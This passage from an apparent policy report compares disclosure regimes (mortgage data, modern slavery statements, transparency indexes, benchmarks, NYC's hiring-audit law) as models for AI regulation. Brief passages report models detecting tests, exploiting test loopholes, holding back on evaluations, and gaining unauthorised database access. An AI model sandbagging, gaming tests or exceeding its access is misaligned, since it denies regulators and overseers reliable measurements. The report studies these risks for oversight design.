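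The study could not measure wrongful refusals, as defined in the earlier example of the invented lender, because it had no record of who would have repaid. It modelled the factors lenders considered, which may not be the ones that best predict default.

American law already banned racial discrimination in lending, so HMDA needed to lead to enforcement of that law rather than to a new standard. Multinational Monitor (1992) complained that bank regulators would not systematically review individual banks' loan files or send in testers with matching credentials to see whether race changed the outcome. Munnell and colleagues doubted that ordinary inspections would find much. Most refused applications had some genuine flaw, and most banks received few minority applications, so the researchers could see the bias only after pooling many lenders' files. An auditor who examines one company's AI system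 at a time could miss a pattern for the same reason.

### Eleven years of modern slavery statements

Section 54 of the UK's Modern Slavery Act 2015 covers companies that do business in Britain and have a turnover of at least £36 million. The Home Office estimates that it covers around 22,000 organisations. Each must publish a yearly statement of what it has done to keep slavery out of its business and supply chains, or state that it has done nothing. According to the Home Office's *Immigration and Asylum Bill* (2026), an assessment of planned reforms, the government hoped for a "race to the top" in which consumers, investors and campaigners would read the statements and push companies to do more.

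Many companies did not publish a proper statement. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *UK Modern Slavery Act* (2021), based on more than 16,000 statements over five years, found that 40% of companies persistently failed to comply. An independent review of the Act had estimated that more than a third of eligible firms did not comply. In 2026 the Home Office described the level of non-compliance as "unknown", which was partly why it did not estimate what new fines would cost companies.

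Ministers could have asked the High Court to order a company to publish, but DLA Piper (2026), a law firm, reports that there has never been any enforcement action. The law also let companies decide what to write, and many produced general statements that ignored the risks in their own industries. Gad and Young (2026), in *We Scored Every FTSE 350 Modern Slavery Statement*, observe that most companies treat the statement as a compliance exercise. Because there was no common measure, Gad and Young built their own tool to score the statements of Britain's largest listed companies.

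Reporting has become less detailed in at least one respect. In 2021 the government opened a central registry where companies can upload their statements and declare which recommended topics they cover. In the Home Office's *Data about the modern slavery statement registry*, the number of organisations covering performance indicators fell from 9,473 in 2024 to 7,628 in 2025, although the number covering supply chains rose slightly. Osborne Clarke's *Why are fewer businesses setting goals to combat modern slavery?* notes a similar drop in the share of companies setting goals, from over three-quarters in 2023 to just over half. Without goals or indicators, readers cannot use a company's statement to check whether it made the progress it promised the year before.

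The government introduced a bill in June 2026 to strengthen section 54, and it reached the House of Lords on 18 November. Companies would have to cover six topics in their statements and file them in the registry, and a company that failed to comply could face a penalty of up to £1 million or 1% of turnover, whichever is higher. The bill would still not require any minimum level of action against slavery, so a company could comply by reporting on all six topics and explaining why it had taken no steps.

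*Strengthening Transparency in Supply Chains in the Immigration and Asylum Bill* (2026), from the British legal research institute BIICL, therefore expects more companies to publish statements but little improvement in the statements themselves. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre had already given up on reporting as the main tool. It wants companies to be liable for failing to prevent abuses unless they can show that they checked their suppliers carefully. The EU and the United States have moved towards requiring companies to check their suppliers and banning goods made with forced labour. According to the Home Office, British companies have also asked for a stronger regime, because those that spend money on the problem are at a disadvantage against those that don't.

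### What the cases had, and what AI has

| Case | Agreed unit | Outside check | Regulator with power to act | Trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York buildings | Tonnes of emissions per square foot | A registered professional certifies each report, and the city can audit it | Yes, with penalties set by formula | City climate targets, with no single scandal |
| Toxic releases | Pounds of each chemical, often estimated | Weak | Yes, under separate air-pollution law | The Bhopal disaster |
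| Mortgages | Refusal rates by race, without credit data | Boston Fed economists obtained details from loan files | Yes, but critics said regulators rarely looked | Redlining complaints, then the 1991 figures |
| Modern slavery statements | None | None required | A court order that ministers never sought | No single scandal behind the 2026 bill |

Four cases can't prove which conditions are necessary, but they make some explanations less likely. New York adopted caps without a scandal, so a legislature doesn't have to wait for one. Bhopal led to a reporting law, but the limits on air pollution took another Act of Congress. Bernard (2024), in *Constructing Transparency Reporting for AI Foundation Models*, points out that financial reporting rules came only after scandals, by which time people knew much better what companies needed to report. A scandal may therefore matter more because people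 learn about the harm from it than because it creates pressure.

The unit and the regulator seem to matter more. New York had both, and it is the only one of the four places where reporting led fairly directly to a numerical limit on the thing reported. The quality of a measurement also depends on who produces it. A building's owner reports energy use that a utility company has already metered and billed, and any further figures are calculated from it by multiplication. By contrast, a chemical plant estimates its own releases, and a company decides how to describe its own supply chain.

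These conditions exist in some areas of AI but not in others. A scoring model for loans or job applications can have an agreed unit, such as the wrongful-refusal rate, and lending regulators already have legal powers. The mortgage case is the closest guide for such systems. Reported averages will show which lenders or employers to suspect, but a regulator will need the underlying files to find out whether the suspicion is right. A disclosure law for these systems should therefore include the power to demand those files. The Boston survey suggests that obtaining them need not be expensive.

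Reporting on the most advanced general-purpose models is closer to the modern slavery case. Lawmakers can measure a model's size by the computation used to train it, but there is no accepted unit for how much it would help someone carry out a cyberattack or build a weapon. Developers mostly run their own tests and report the results themselves. Bernard expects outsiders to have little chance of verifying these reports unless the law gives them access or requires audits. Laws that let each developer write its own safety framework, without setting minimum content for its promises, also share section 54's main defect.

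Some places, such as the EU, do back them with stronger sanctions. But a fine for failing to report would mainly produce more reports, as BIICL expects in Britain, and would not supply the missing unit.

The recent incidents in which AI models gained unauthorised access to outside databases may trigger a demand for limits on AI. If that demand comes before anyone has agreed on a metric, legislators will probably use wording as vague as the AI Act's "appropriate level of accuracy".

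## Making reports comparable: indicators, scores and model tests

New York could cap building emissions because every owner already reported in the same units. AI reporting has no settled unit. Some researchers have tried to create one by scoring what companies disclose about themselves. Others have tried giving models tasks and counting how many they complete, which produces a number that a law could limit more directly.

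### One form for every company

The old platform reports were hard to compare, but Bommasani and colleagues found practices worth copying in the better ones. Those reports put everything in one place, followed a clear structure and explained terms that an outsider might misread.

They proposed combining these habits with fixed questions in a Foundation Model Transparency Report, a form with 100 items. A foundation model is a large general-purpose model, such as GPT-4, that other companies build products on. The items cover the data, labour and computing used to build the model, its abilities and risks, and its use after release. A company that won't answer an item should leave it on the form and, where possible, give a reason, so readers can see the gap.

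The form covers methods as well as figures because comparing two accurate figures can mislead readers if the methods differ. When Google launched its Gemini model in 2023, it compared Gemini's score on MMLU, a widely used exam for language models, with that of OpenAI's GPT-4. Google prompted Gemini to reason step by step, while GPT-4's score came from a simpler set-up with five worked examples. Running the same exam with different software can even change which model ranks first.

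Counts of misuse are just as hard to compare. A company that looks harder for violations of its rules will find more of them and seem to have a worse problem than a company that barely looks. Bommasani and colleagues suggest borrowing a method from social media, where some companies check a random sample of posts and use it to estimate the total number of violations.

Governments were asking for much less detail. The researchers compared their 100 items with six government policies in early 2024 and found that 57 appeared in none of them. The EU's AI Act covered 30, and President Biden's executive order covered five.

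### How the transparency index works

The 100 items came from *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023), which used them to score ten companies. On average, the companies earned 63% of the points available for basic facts about the model, but only 17% of those for labour and for computing.

Each item, or indicator, is a yes-or-no question worth one point, with a name, a short definition and notes on what would satisfy it. One example is whether the company discloses how much computation it used in the final training run. Two researchers score every indicator independently. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), reports that the two researchers disagreed on 138 of 1,300 decisions and settled those by discussion. Each company then sees its draft score and can contest it or disclose more. These responses raised the average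 score by nearly ten points in 2025.

The total score is a simple sum of the indicators, so a company gains as much from naming its cloud provider as from publishing an evaluation of its model's risks.

| Edition | Companies | Average | Highest | Source of the information | Indicators |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 | Researchers searched public documents | Original 100 |
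| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 | Companies wrote their own reports | Same 100 |
| December 2025 | 13 | 41 | 95 | Seven companies wrote reports; researchers prepared the other six | 55 new, 36 altered, 9 unchanged |

The lowest score was 12 in 2023 (Amazon) and 14 in 2025 (Midjourney and xAI). IBM's 95 is the highest score so far. The 81-point gap between IBM and the lowest scorers in 2025 suggests that a company's own choices explain its score more than industry-wide pressure does.

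### Why the scores rose and fell

The questions stayed the same between 2023 and 2024, but in 2024 the researchers asked the companies for answers instead of searching for them. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2024) reports that companies disclosed previously unpublished information on an average of 16.6 indicators each. This accounts for much of the 21-point rise, although OpenAI's score rose by only one point. The improvement was real because the public learned new facts, but companies disclosed many of them because the researchers asked.

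The fall in 2025 is harder to interpret because the questions, the companies and the reporting method all changed at once. Under the old indicator on a model's abilities, a company could earn the point by clearly describing several of them, even in terms as broad as "text generation". The new one requires a list of the abilities the company specifically trained for. Seven companies agreed to write reports, down from fourteen a year earlier, and the reports researchers prepared for other companies scored about half as much.

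A fairer comparison uses only the seven companies that wrote their own reports in both years. Their published scores average 56 in 2024 and 54 in 2025, a fall of two points rather than 17. Some companies' scores changed much more. IBM gained 31 points and Writer 16, while the other five fell, including Meta, which dropped from 60 to 31.

The best evidence of a decline is the specific facts that companies stopped publishing. In 2024 AI21 Labs disclosed the size of its training data (1.2 trillion tokens, the word fragments that models process) and OpenAI named its cloud provider, but neither did so in 2025. Companies also lost some points because their products changed. Mistral lost the point for openly released weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because its new flagship model was closed.

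Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*, an announcement from the university institute that hosts the index, tells readers to keep the new criteria in mind, but more people will probably see the title than that advice. A regulator who updates a measure should run the old and new versions side by side for at least one year, so that people can tell changes in conduct from changes in the questions.

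The index measures openness, so a company could score 100 while selling a dangerous model. A company also gets credit for saying it lacks a piece of information and naming whoever holds it. A legislature could turn the indicators into law fairly easily, since each has written criteria and a yes-or-no answer, but the result would only be a stricter duty to disclose. For instance, seven of the thirteen companies disclosed the level at which they would consider a risk unacceptable, which is now expected of the largest developers under laws and codes such as SB 53 and the EU's code of practice. A company gets the same point for this disclosure whether the level it sets is reckless or cautious.

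### Scoring process and safety

The Hiroshima reporting framework covers companies' processes. The G7 countries agreed on a voluntary code of conduct for advanced AI in 2023. Since February 2025, the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, has collected and published companies' reports on how they follow the code. The first version of the framework had 39 mostly open-ended questions on topics such as risk assessment, security and governance.

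The first HAIP reports are hard to compare, although OECD's *From “black box AI” to operational AI transparency* describes the results as "comparable, repeatable disclosures" that governments can aggregate. *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reviewed all 24 submissions received by November 2025, which ran from 9 to 60 pages. Thirteen described practices across a whole company, ten mixed these with details of specific models, and one focused mainly on models. Many questions took the form "Does your organization do X?", which invites companies to answer yes and offer reassurance. Most companies did not clearly separate current practices from planned ones, and they rarely included figures such as error rates.

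The format's looseness was partly deliberate, because a rigid form would have put off small firms and companies that don't build models. Bogen and colleagues point out that firms may also resist a format that makes reports comparable if it would expose gaps in their practices. Participants in an earlier study objected to a proposal to rank or score the reports.

The OECD launched a second version in May, with a simpler structure and separate questions for companies that build models, build applications or use them (OECD, 2026). More than 50 organisations pledged to complete it, including Amazon, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. The new version should make answers easier to compare, but the announced changes don't include an independent check of whether the answers are true.

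The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) tries to grade safety itself. The institute, a non-profit that campaigns on large-scale risks from AI, gathered evidence on nine companies under 37 indicators in six domains, from risk assessment to protection for whistleblowers. Seven outside experts graded each company from A to F in each domain. Anthropic came first with a C+, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The institute kept 35 indicators from the previous edition, so the grades are easier to follow over time than the transparency scores.

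The safety grades would be much harder to enforce. Each expert decides how much weight to give each indicator, and the individual grades are confidential, so nobody else can repeat the calculation. Ten of the indicators concern information sharing, so a company can improve its safety grade partly by publishing more. One of the ten is whether the company endorsed a 2025 public statement on superintelligence, and another is whether it answered the institute's own survey. Journalists and investors can use this kind of expert judgement, but a company facing a fine would reasonably ask which rule it had broken.

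### What a test would have to show

Suppose a law let developers release a model without extra safeguards only if the model could complete fewer than 20% of a defined class of cyberattack tasks. A benchmark (a fixed set of test tasks) seems the natural way to enforce this limit on what a model can do.

The tasks would first have to represent the ability that the law is concerned with. Researchers call this construct validity, a term from psychology, where people also try to measure things they cannot observe directly. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language model benchmarks and found weaknesses in almost all of them. About a fifth did not define what they measured, and nearly half of the definitions given were contested. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. About 12% relied entirely on material chosen for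 convenience, and another 27% relied on it in part.

Test material chosen for convenience can distort a score in ways that are easy to miss. For example, questions from a mathematics exam that bans calculators use numbers that are easy to work with by hand, so a model that does well may still fail with larger numbers. About a fifth of the benchmarks also required answers in a particular format. In the cyberattack test, a model that could break into a network but formatted its report badly might be judged harmless.

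*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) argues that fair regulation of AI abilities needs further evidence that scores on different tests of the same ability agree and that scores on tests of different abilities differ. If a model's cyberattack score merely tracked its general ability, a limit on the score would in effect be a limit on generally capable models. Some hiring laws avoid most of this difficulty by using a ratio of selection rates, which is based on actual decisions about applicants.

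### Eighteen successes in a hundred

Assume that the cyberattack tasks are valid, and that a model completes 18 of 100. It seems to be under the 20% limit. But the 100 tasks are only a sample of all the tasks the law has in mind, and another hundred might have produced 14 successes or 23. The Wilson formula, a standard method for proportions, gives the range of true success rates that fit the result:

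(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed rate (0.18), n is the number of tasks (100), and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. The range is about 12% to 27%, which includes the limit, so the test cannot show whether the model complies.

| Successes out of 100 | What the result shows about a 20% limit |
|---|---|
| 12 or fewer | The true rate is probably below it |
| 13 to 27 | The test does not settle the matter |
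| 28 or more | The true rate is probably above it |

The law would therefore have to specify who loses when the result is unclear. If the regulator must prove a breach, the regulator needs at least 28 successes, and a model with a true rate of 25% would produce that many only a little more than a quarter of the time. If the developer must prove compliance, the developer needs 12 or fewer, and a model with a true rate of 18% would score that low less than one time in ten. Adding tasks would narrow the range, but the test would need about 1,540 of them before the whole range fell below 20% for a model that succeeded on 18%, and writing that many realistic cyberattack tasks would be expensive.

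Few benchmarks come with this kind of calculation. Bean and colleagues found that only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. The formula also assumes that the tasks are a random sample of the whole class, so its range leaves out any error from a badly chosen set.

The number of attempts can matter even more than the number of tasks. If the model has an 18% chance of completing each task on each independent attempt, its chance of failing ten times in a row is 0.82¹⁰, or about 14%, so allowing ten attempts raises its success rate to about 86%. Allowing just two raises it to 33%, well over the limit.

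That calculation treats every task as equally hard. If the model always solved 18 of the tasks and never solved the other 82, ten attempts would still give 18%. Real models fall between these two cases, so nobody can convert a one-attempt score into a ten-attempt score without running the test again.

A developer free to choose the number of attempts would report the result for a single attempt. The rule therefore has to set the number, and the right number depends on the harm. A criminal attacking a company's network can usually keep trying, so the cyberattack test should allow many attempts. A model that reads medical scans may get only one chance with each patient, so its test should allow only one.

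### How a good test goes bad

A valid and precise test can still lose its value if models have seen its questions in training. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (2026) lists independence from the test-taker among the basic statistical conditions for a benchmark, alongside representative items and a large enough set. Models learn from huge amounts of internet text, which often includes published test questions. On a test of a hundred tasks, a model that could really do 10% of them would score about 19% if it had memorised ten. Wan and colleagues found in 2025 that twelve of thirteen companies published results on their models' abilities, but none adequately disclosed how far the training data overlapped with the tests.

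Leaked test questions help a company pass a test of minimum competence, such as one for reading scans. If a rule instead limits dangerous abilities, memorised answers make the model look more dangerous, but a company that knows the questions could train the model to fail or refuse those questions specifically.

Some models also behave differently when tested. The *International AI Safety Report* found in 2026 that it had become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in the tests. Adding more tasks doesn't solve this problem, since a model that holds back on 100 tasks can also hold back on 1,540.

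Rapid progress also makes tests less useful. Stanford HAI's *The 2026 AI Index Report* (2026) shows accuracy on OSWorld, a test of operating a computer, rising from about 5% in 2024 to 66.3% in 2025, close to the human baseline of about 72%. A legislature that set a limit of 50% in 2024 would probably have expected models to take years to reach it. Free Systems' *Model Cards*, a site that turns 28 models' documentation into trading cards for easier comparison, lists OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, from September 2026, at 99.9 on ARC-AGI-3, a test of interactive reasoning. Once several models score near the top of a test, it can no longer show which is more capable or how much the next one has improved.

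Companies also train their models, or write their reports, to score well on whatever is measured. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) cites a European Commission review that lists gaming and misaligned incentives among nine systemic problems with AI benchmarks. In a mild example from the transparency index, its researchers gave companies a sample answer for each indicator for the first time in 2025, and almost every one of IBM's disclosures followed the format of those answers. IBM's score rose from 64 to 95.

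That kind of imitation helped readers, because IBM published real information. Measurement can also improve products. In 2018 researchers reported large differences in accuracy between demographic groups in three companies' facial recognition systems. A year later all three had narrowed the gap considerably, while two companies the first study had not covered still had large gaps. The danger is greater when a company can raise its score without improving what the score is meant to measure, for example by training its model on the test questions.

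### Fixed protocols, secret questions and official testers

A fixed protocol would give every model the same number of attempts at a task. The rule, or a technical document under it, would specify that number, along with the tasks, the tools and computing time available to the model, and how to score a partial success. Publishing the code and prompts would let outsiders repeat the test. Wan and colleagues found that only AI21 Labs and IBM did this for tests of ability, and only IBM for tests of risk.

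But an overly rigid protocol can understate what a model can do. Better prompts or tools often improve a model's results, and a criminal can look for them too. For dangerous abilities, the protocol should therefore set a minimum effort for finding such improvements and allow the tester to go further.

Keeping test questions secret reduces the risk that they leak or that developers prepare their models for them. A regulator could still publish the rules and some sample tasks, while withholding the scored tasks and replacing them after each round. It would also have to be careful about where it ran the test, because a developer could record any tasks sent to a model on its own servers, and they might not stay secret.

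A regulator that runs the test itself and reports every run also prevents developers from choosing which result to publish. Suppose a developer privately tests a model with a true success rate of 25% on ten fresh sets of 100 tasks. The model would have roughly a two-in-three chance of scoring below 20% on at least one set, and the developer could report only that one. NIST's tests of facial recognition software show that a government agency can run such tests for a narrow product. For the most advanced models, it would need expert staff, a lot of computing time and the developer's cooperation.

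None of these measures stops a model from recognising a test. A regulator could compare test results with records of real use, or examine the model's internal workings for signs that it is holding back. Both require far more access than sending questions and reading the answers requires.

With these precautions, a benchmark could probably be used to set a binding limit for a narrow system with plenty of test cases. For general-purpose models, a score above a set level could instead oblige the developer to accept a fuller outside assessment before release. The level could be set low, perhaps at 13 successes out of 100 in the cyberattack example, because a false alarm would cause the developer some delay and expense but wouldn't by itself block the product. The test result could then be less certain, but the law would depend on the assessors and on what developers let them see.

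## Disclosure rules for hiring tools and government algorithms

Hiring software is a narrow system that regulators can measure fairly easily. In 2021, New York City passed Local Law 144, the first law in the world to require bias audits of commercial algorithms. Enforcement began in July 2023. Employers must have an outside auditor calculate how the software's choices differ by sex and race, and must publish the figures, but the law doesn't limit how large the differences can be.

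### Which hiring tools count

The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) applies to software that uses statistics or AI to give candidates a score, ranking or recommendation, if employers use this output to "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. The city's 2023 rules defined that phrase narrowly. A tool counts only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached another way, such as a recruiter's judgement.

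An employer might choose whom to interview using a software score, a writing sample and a recruiter's rating. The law covers the tool if the score counts for 40% and the others for 30% each, but not if each counts for one third, even though the software is the same and many of the same people would probably get interviews.

The law covers screening at any stage, including a first review of CVs. It doesn't cover software that searches a database for people who have not yet applied, according to *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), a guide from the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), the city agency that enforces the law.

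### The yearly audit, the posting and the fines

An employer may not use a covered tool unless an independent auditor has audited it within the past year. The tool's vendor may arrange the audit, and several employers may share one, but each employer remains responsible for having it done. Auditors may not work for the employer or the vendor or have a financial stake in either. The city doesn't approve or register auditors.

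The employer must then post a summary on its website. The summary gives the date of the audit, the source of the data, the date the employer began using the tool, and the number of applicants, selection rate and impact ratio for each group. It must also state how many people the auditor left out because their sex or race was unknown. The employer must notify candidates who live in the city at least ten business days before using the tool on them. Candidates can ask for another selection process, but the employer doesn't have to provide one unless another law requires it.

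A first violation costs up to $500, and later ones cost between $500 and $1,500. Each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation. In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) put the theoretical maximum at $547,500 a year and point out that a discrimination lawsuit can cost an employer far more.

### Calculating an impact ratio

The impact ratio compares each group with the group the tool selects most often:

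impact ratio = group's selection rate ÷ highest group's selection rate

The city's rules include an invented example of a tool that chooses applicants for interviews. These are its four largest racial and ethnic groups:

| Group | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 797 | 412 | 51.7% | 1.00 |
| Hispanic or Latino | 408 | 204 | 50.0% | 0.97 |
| Asian | 616 | 302 | 49.0% | 0.95 |
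| Black | 390 | 170 | 43.6% | 0.84 |

The auditor repeats the calculation for men and women, and for combinations such as Black women.

American employers commonly compare such figures with the four-fifths rule, a federal rule of thumb. Under this rule, federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence that a selection method harms a group (Gerchick, Encarnación et al., 2025, *Auditing the Audits*). Local Law 144 doesn't adopt this or any other threshold, so an employer whose tool has a ratio of 0.5 can publish the figure and keep using the tool without breaching that law. DCWP tells employers that the law requires no specific action in response to an audit's results, although they must still obey laws against discrimination.

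Making 0.8 a legal limit would take more than adding a sentence to the law. In the city's example, the only ratio below 0.8 is 0.79, for Native American women. The tool selected seven of the 17, and selecting one more would have raised their ratio to 0.90. The rules let auditors leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, which avoids such unreliable ratios but may leave no one checking how the tool treats the smallest groups.

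The impact ratio can also miss unequal outcomes when a tool scores candidates instead of selecting them, because the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. If 100 men and 100 women apply and 50 of each score above the median, the ratio is 1.00. If the employer then interviews only the top 20, and 15 of those are men, women are a third as likely as men to get an interview, but the published ratio is still 1.00.

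Missing data can matter even more. The city's example leaves out 250 people of unknown sex or race. If all 250 were Black and the tool had rejected them all, the ratio for Black applicants would fall from 0.84 to 0.51. If it had selected them all, Black applicants would become the group selected most often, and the ratio for white applicants would fall to 0.79. Gerchick and colleagues applied this method to real audits and found that 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8 in the worst case. They accept that the worst case is unlikely, but when they assumed that the missing applicants had the same mix of backgrounds as the others, the share was still 28%.

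### What employers published

For *Null Compliance*, 155 students at Cornell University searched the websites of 391 employers in October and November 2023, spending up to 30 minutes on each, as a determined job seeker might. The researchers checked the students' findings and wrote to the employers to ask about anything the search had missed. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Of the 267 employers with open jobs in New York City, 14 had posted an audit report.

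Wright and colleagues do not conclude from these poor results that the other employers broke the law. An employer with no posted audit might not use such software, or might have decided that its software falls outside the definition. It might be looking for an auditor, or have chosen not to publish its audit. Some employers might have posted the report where nobody could find it, or never have heard of the law. The researchers call this "null compliance", meaning that an outsider can't tell whether a missing report is a breach. They could count the employers that complied but could not calculate a compliance rate, because nobody knows how many employers the law covers.

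The employers' replies show how much the law's coverage depends on their own reading of the definition. Of the 26 that answered, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One company used the tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for jobs in the city. Another posted an audit with a long disclaimer in which it argued that its tool wasn't covered.

Coverage under Local Law 144 depends on how much weight a recruiter gives a score. Only the employer knows this weight, and the employer can change it at any time. Coverage under New York's building law depends instead on floor area, so the city can list the buildings it covers.

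The sample was not typical of the city's employers, since most came from a list of firms that had hired Cornell graduates. The students also did not apply for jobs, so they could not see notices that employers sent only to applicants. But later work is consistent with their findings. By November 2024, after more than a year of searching, Gerchick and colleagues had found 44 reports covering 116 audits of particular tools and jobs. They found audits for only about 2% of the 500 largest American companies, although nearly all of them use software to track applicants.

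### What the published audits contained

In the first reports, Wright and colleagues found that only nine of 386 impact ratios were below 0.8. Gerchick and colleagues examined a larger, later collection and found that 53% of audits contained at least one ratio below 0.8. The two findings are less contradictory than they seem, because each audit contains many ratios and needs only one below 0.8 to count toward the 53%.

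Employers may also have published mainly their better results. In interviews for a companion study, auditors said that many tools on the market had ratios below 0.8, and several auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it. A low published ratio could help a rejected applicant sue, so an employer's lawyers might reasonably choose to risk a city fine rather than publish the audit. Wright and colleagues can't prove that employers published selectively, though one employer took down a report with ratios below 0.8 for two groups.

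Auditors also interpreted a simple formula differently. By definition an impact ratio can't exceed 1, but 54% of the audits that Gerchick and colleagues examined included one that did, usually because auditors disagreed about which group to compare with. In 86% of audits, they could not find the legally required date when the employer began using the tool. The rules allow invented "test data" when there are too few real applicants, but some auditors had used a random number generator to produce the scores, so those results don't show how the tool treats people.

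Part of the trouble is that the city specified the calculation but little else. Cen and Alur observe in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) that the rules let the auditor decide how to access the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

### How the city enforced the law

New York State's comptroller audited DCWP's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. Hoodline (2026) reports that DCWP relied on complaints and received only two about hiring tools in that period. Candidates rarely know that software has rejected them, so few would have reason to complain.

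People who tried to complain might not have got through. The auditors called the city's helpline posing as complainants, and 75% of their calls never reached the agency, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, by Timko and Schmidt, reports that staff told one caller to take the complaint to the employer accused of breaking the law.

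DCWP had also reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem. The comptroller's staff reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 possible violations, which concerned audit quality, auditor independence, data and posting. DCWP had arranged to get technical help from the city's technology office but had largely not used it.

This is worse for the law's record than the low number of posted audits. The agency missed most of the 17 problems the comptroller saw, and employers' discretion can't explain those problems, since these companies had already published audits under the law that anyone could read.

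DCWP replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and had limited resources. It accepted ten of the comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, and agreed to handle complaints better and review audits more closely. But it declined to look for violations that no one had complained about, or to find out why it received so few complaints. Timko and Schmidt work for DCI Consulting, which conducts these audits and would gain from stricter enforcement, but their account of the findings matches DLA Piper's.

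The agency has since become more aggressive. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a law firm's warning to its clients, describes an agency with more money, more staff, a new research and analytics division and a new commissioner, Sam Levine. His early priorities include pricing, subscriptions and algorithmic decision-making. In May 2026 a bill before the city council proposed an AI oversight office within the agency, with its own complaints portal. Better enforcement could fix the faulty audits, but an employer could still avoid the law by giving the software's score slightly less weight.

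### New York's attempt to list its own algorithms

The city had first tried to learn about its own systems. A law that took effect in 2018 set up a task force on the automated systems that city agencies use to make decisions about people. According to *Transparency, Fairness, Data Protection, Neutrality* (2019), the task force's job included surveying the current use of these systems, and the law also addressed how people affected by a decision could get an explanation.

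The task force had no power to make agencies hand over information. In 2019, members publicly complained that the city would not give them details of the systems they were supposed to assess. Their final report that November offered general principles but no list of systems.

The mayor then created the post of algorithms officer, which a later mayor, Eric Adams, discontinued. City & State (2023) reported that a new law largely kept the requirement that agencies report their algorithmic tools each year. The city's March 2026 report included a record number of tools. But in another audit that year, the state comptroller criticised the city for relying on agencies to report what they use, according to City & State.

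### Public registers in the Netherlands and Britain

The Dutch government opened a national algorithm register in December 2022. Public trust was low after a scandal in which the tax authority, partly guided by a risk-scoring algorithm, wrongly accused thousands of families of childcare benefit fraud. Public bodies use the register to describe each algorithm's purpose, data and legal basis. It had more than 1,000 entries by 2025, but no general law requires public bodies to register their algorithms. When the Netherlands Court of Audit surveyed 70 central government organisations in 2024, they reported 433 AI systems, of which only about 5% were in the register. The organisations had not assessed the risks of more than half of the systems.

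For that survey, the auditors asked every organisation directly, including those that had registered nothing. This gave the Dutch a count of systems to compare with the published entries. New York has no such count for hiring tools.

Britain's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard gives public bodies a template for documenting what a tool does, who is responsible for it and how it affects decisions. The government introduced it in 2021 and made it compulsory for central departments in February 2024, though as a policy with no statutory penalty. By January 2025 the public repository held only 33 records, according to Parliament's Public Accounts Committee. More have been added since, but readers still can't tell whether a department with no records has no relevant tools or has not reported them.

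### The Canadian score that triggers duties

Canada's federal government adopted its Directive on Automated Decision-Making in 2019. Before a department uses a system to make or support decisions about people, it must complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment, a questionnaire about the system's purpose, its data and the harm a wrong decision could do. The answers produce a score, expressed as a percentage of the maximum.

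| Score | Impact level | Who may make the final decision |
|---|---|---|
| 0–25% | I | The system |
| 26–50% | II | The system |
| 51–75% | III | A person |
| 76–100% | IV | A person |

Higher levels also bring stricter requirements for outside review, explanation and approval. A department that uses a Level III system without a human decision-maker breaks a rule that an inspector could check. This makes the Canadian assessment the closest of these public-sector schemes to an enforceable standard, although it governs how departments use a system and sets no maximum error rate.

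The weak point is that departments score themselves. A second set of questions covers steps taken to reduce risk, and a department that earns at least 80% of those points may cut its risk score by 15%. This would lower a score of 56%, which is Level III, to 47.6%, which is Level II, where a person no longer has to make the final decision. An official who wants to automate the decision therefore has a strong reason to answer the second set generously.

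It is also unclear how many government systems the directive covers. The government's first AI register, published in November 2025, listed more than 400 systems, but departments had published only a few dozen impact assessments. Many of the 400 probably don't need one, since the directive doesn't apply to tools such as internal search or translation. The directive is the government's instruction to its own departments, so it doesn't bind private employers or lenders.

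### Duties beyond disclosure in Colorado and Illinois

Colorado tried to put stronger duties on private companies. Its AI Act, signed in May 2024, covered systems that play a substantial part in important decisions, such as those about jobs, loans, housing and health care. Developers and users of these systems would have had to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination. Users would also have had to run a risk management programme, assess each system's impact every year, and let people appeal adverse decisions.

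Courts routinely apply vague wording like "reasonable care" to doctors and drivers, and the yearly assessments would have been easy to check, but the Act never took effect. The governor had signed it with reservations and asked lawmakers to narrow it, and technology companies objected to the cost. In August 2025 the legislature postponed the start from February to June 2026. In May 2026 it replaced the Act with a narrower law that starts in January 2027. The new law drops the duty of care and the impact assessments, and mostly requires notices, explanations of adverse decisions and a chance to ask for human review.

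Under a new Connecticut law, employers must tell candidates from October 2027 which hiring tool they use, what it is for and what data it analyses, according to the Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026). Before passing the law, legislators removed a provision that would have made employers give the main reasons for an adverse decision. Unlike New York City, the state does not require a bias audit, but courts may consider evidence that an employer tested its tool for bias.

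Illinois instead amended its existing civil rights law. Since January 2026, it has been illegal for employers there to use AI in a way that has the effect of discriminating against a protected group, whether or not they intend to. The amendment also bans using ZIP codes as a stand-in for race or other protected characteristics. Lawmakers created this binding rule on outcomes by extending to software a prohibition that courts already knew how to apply, not by building on years of AI reports.

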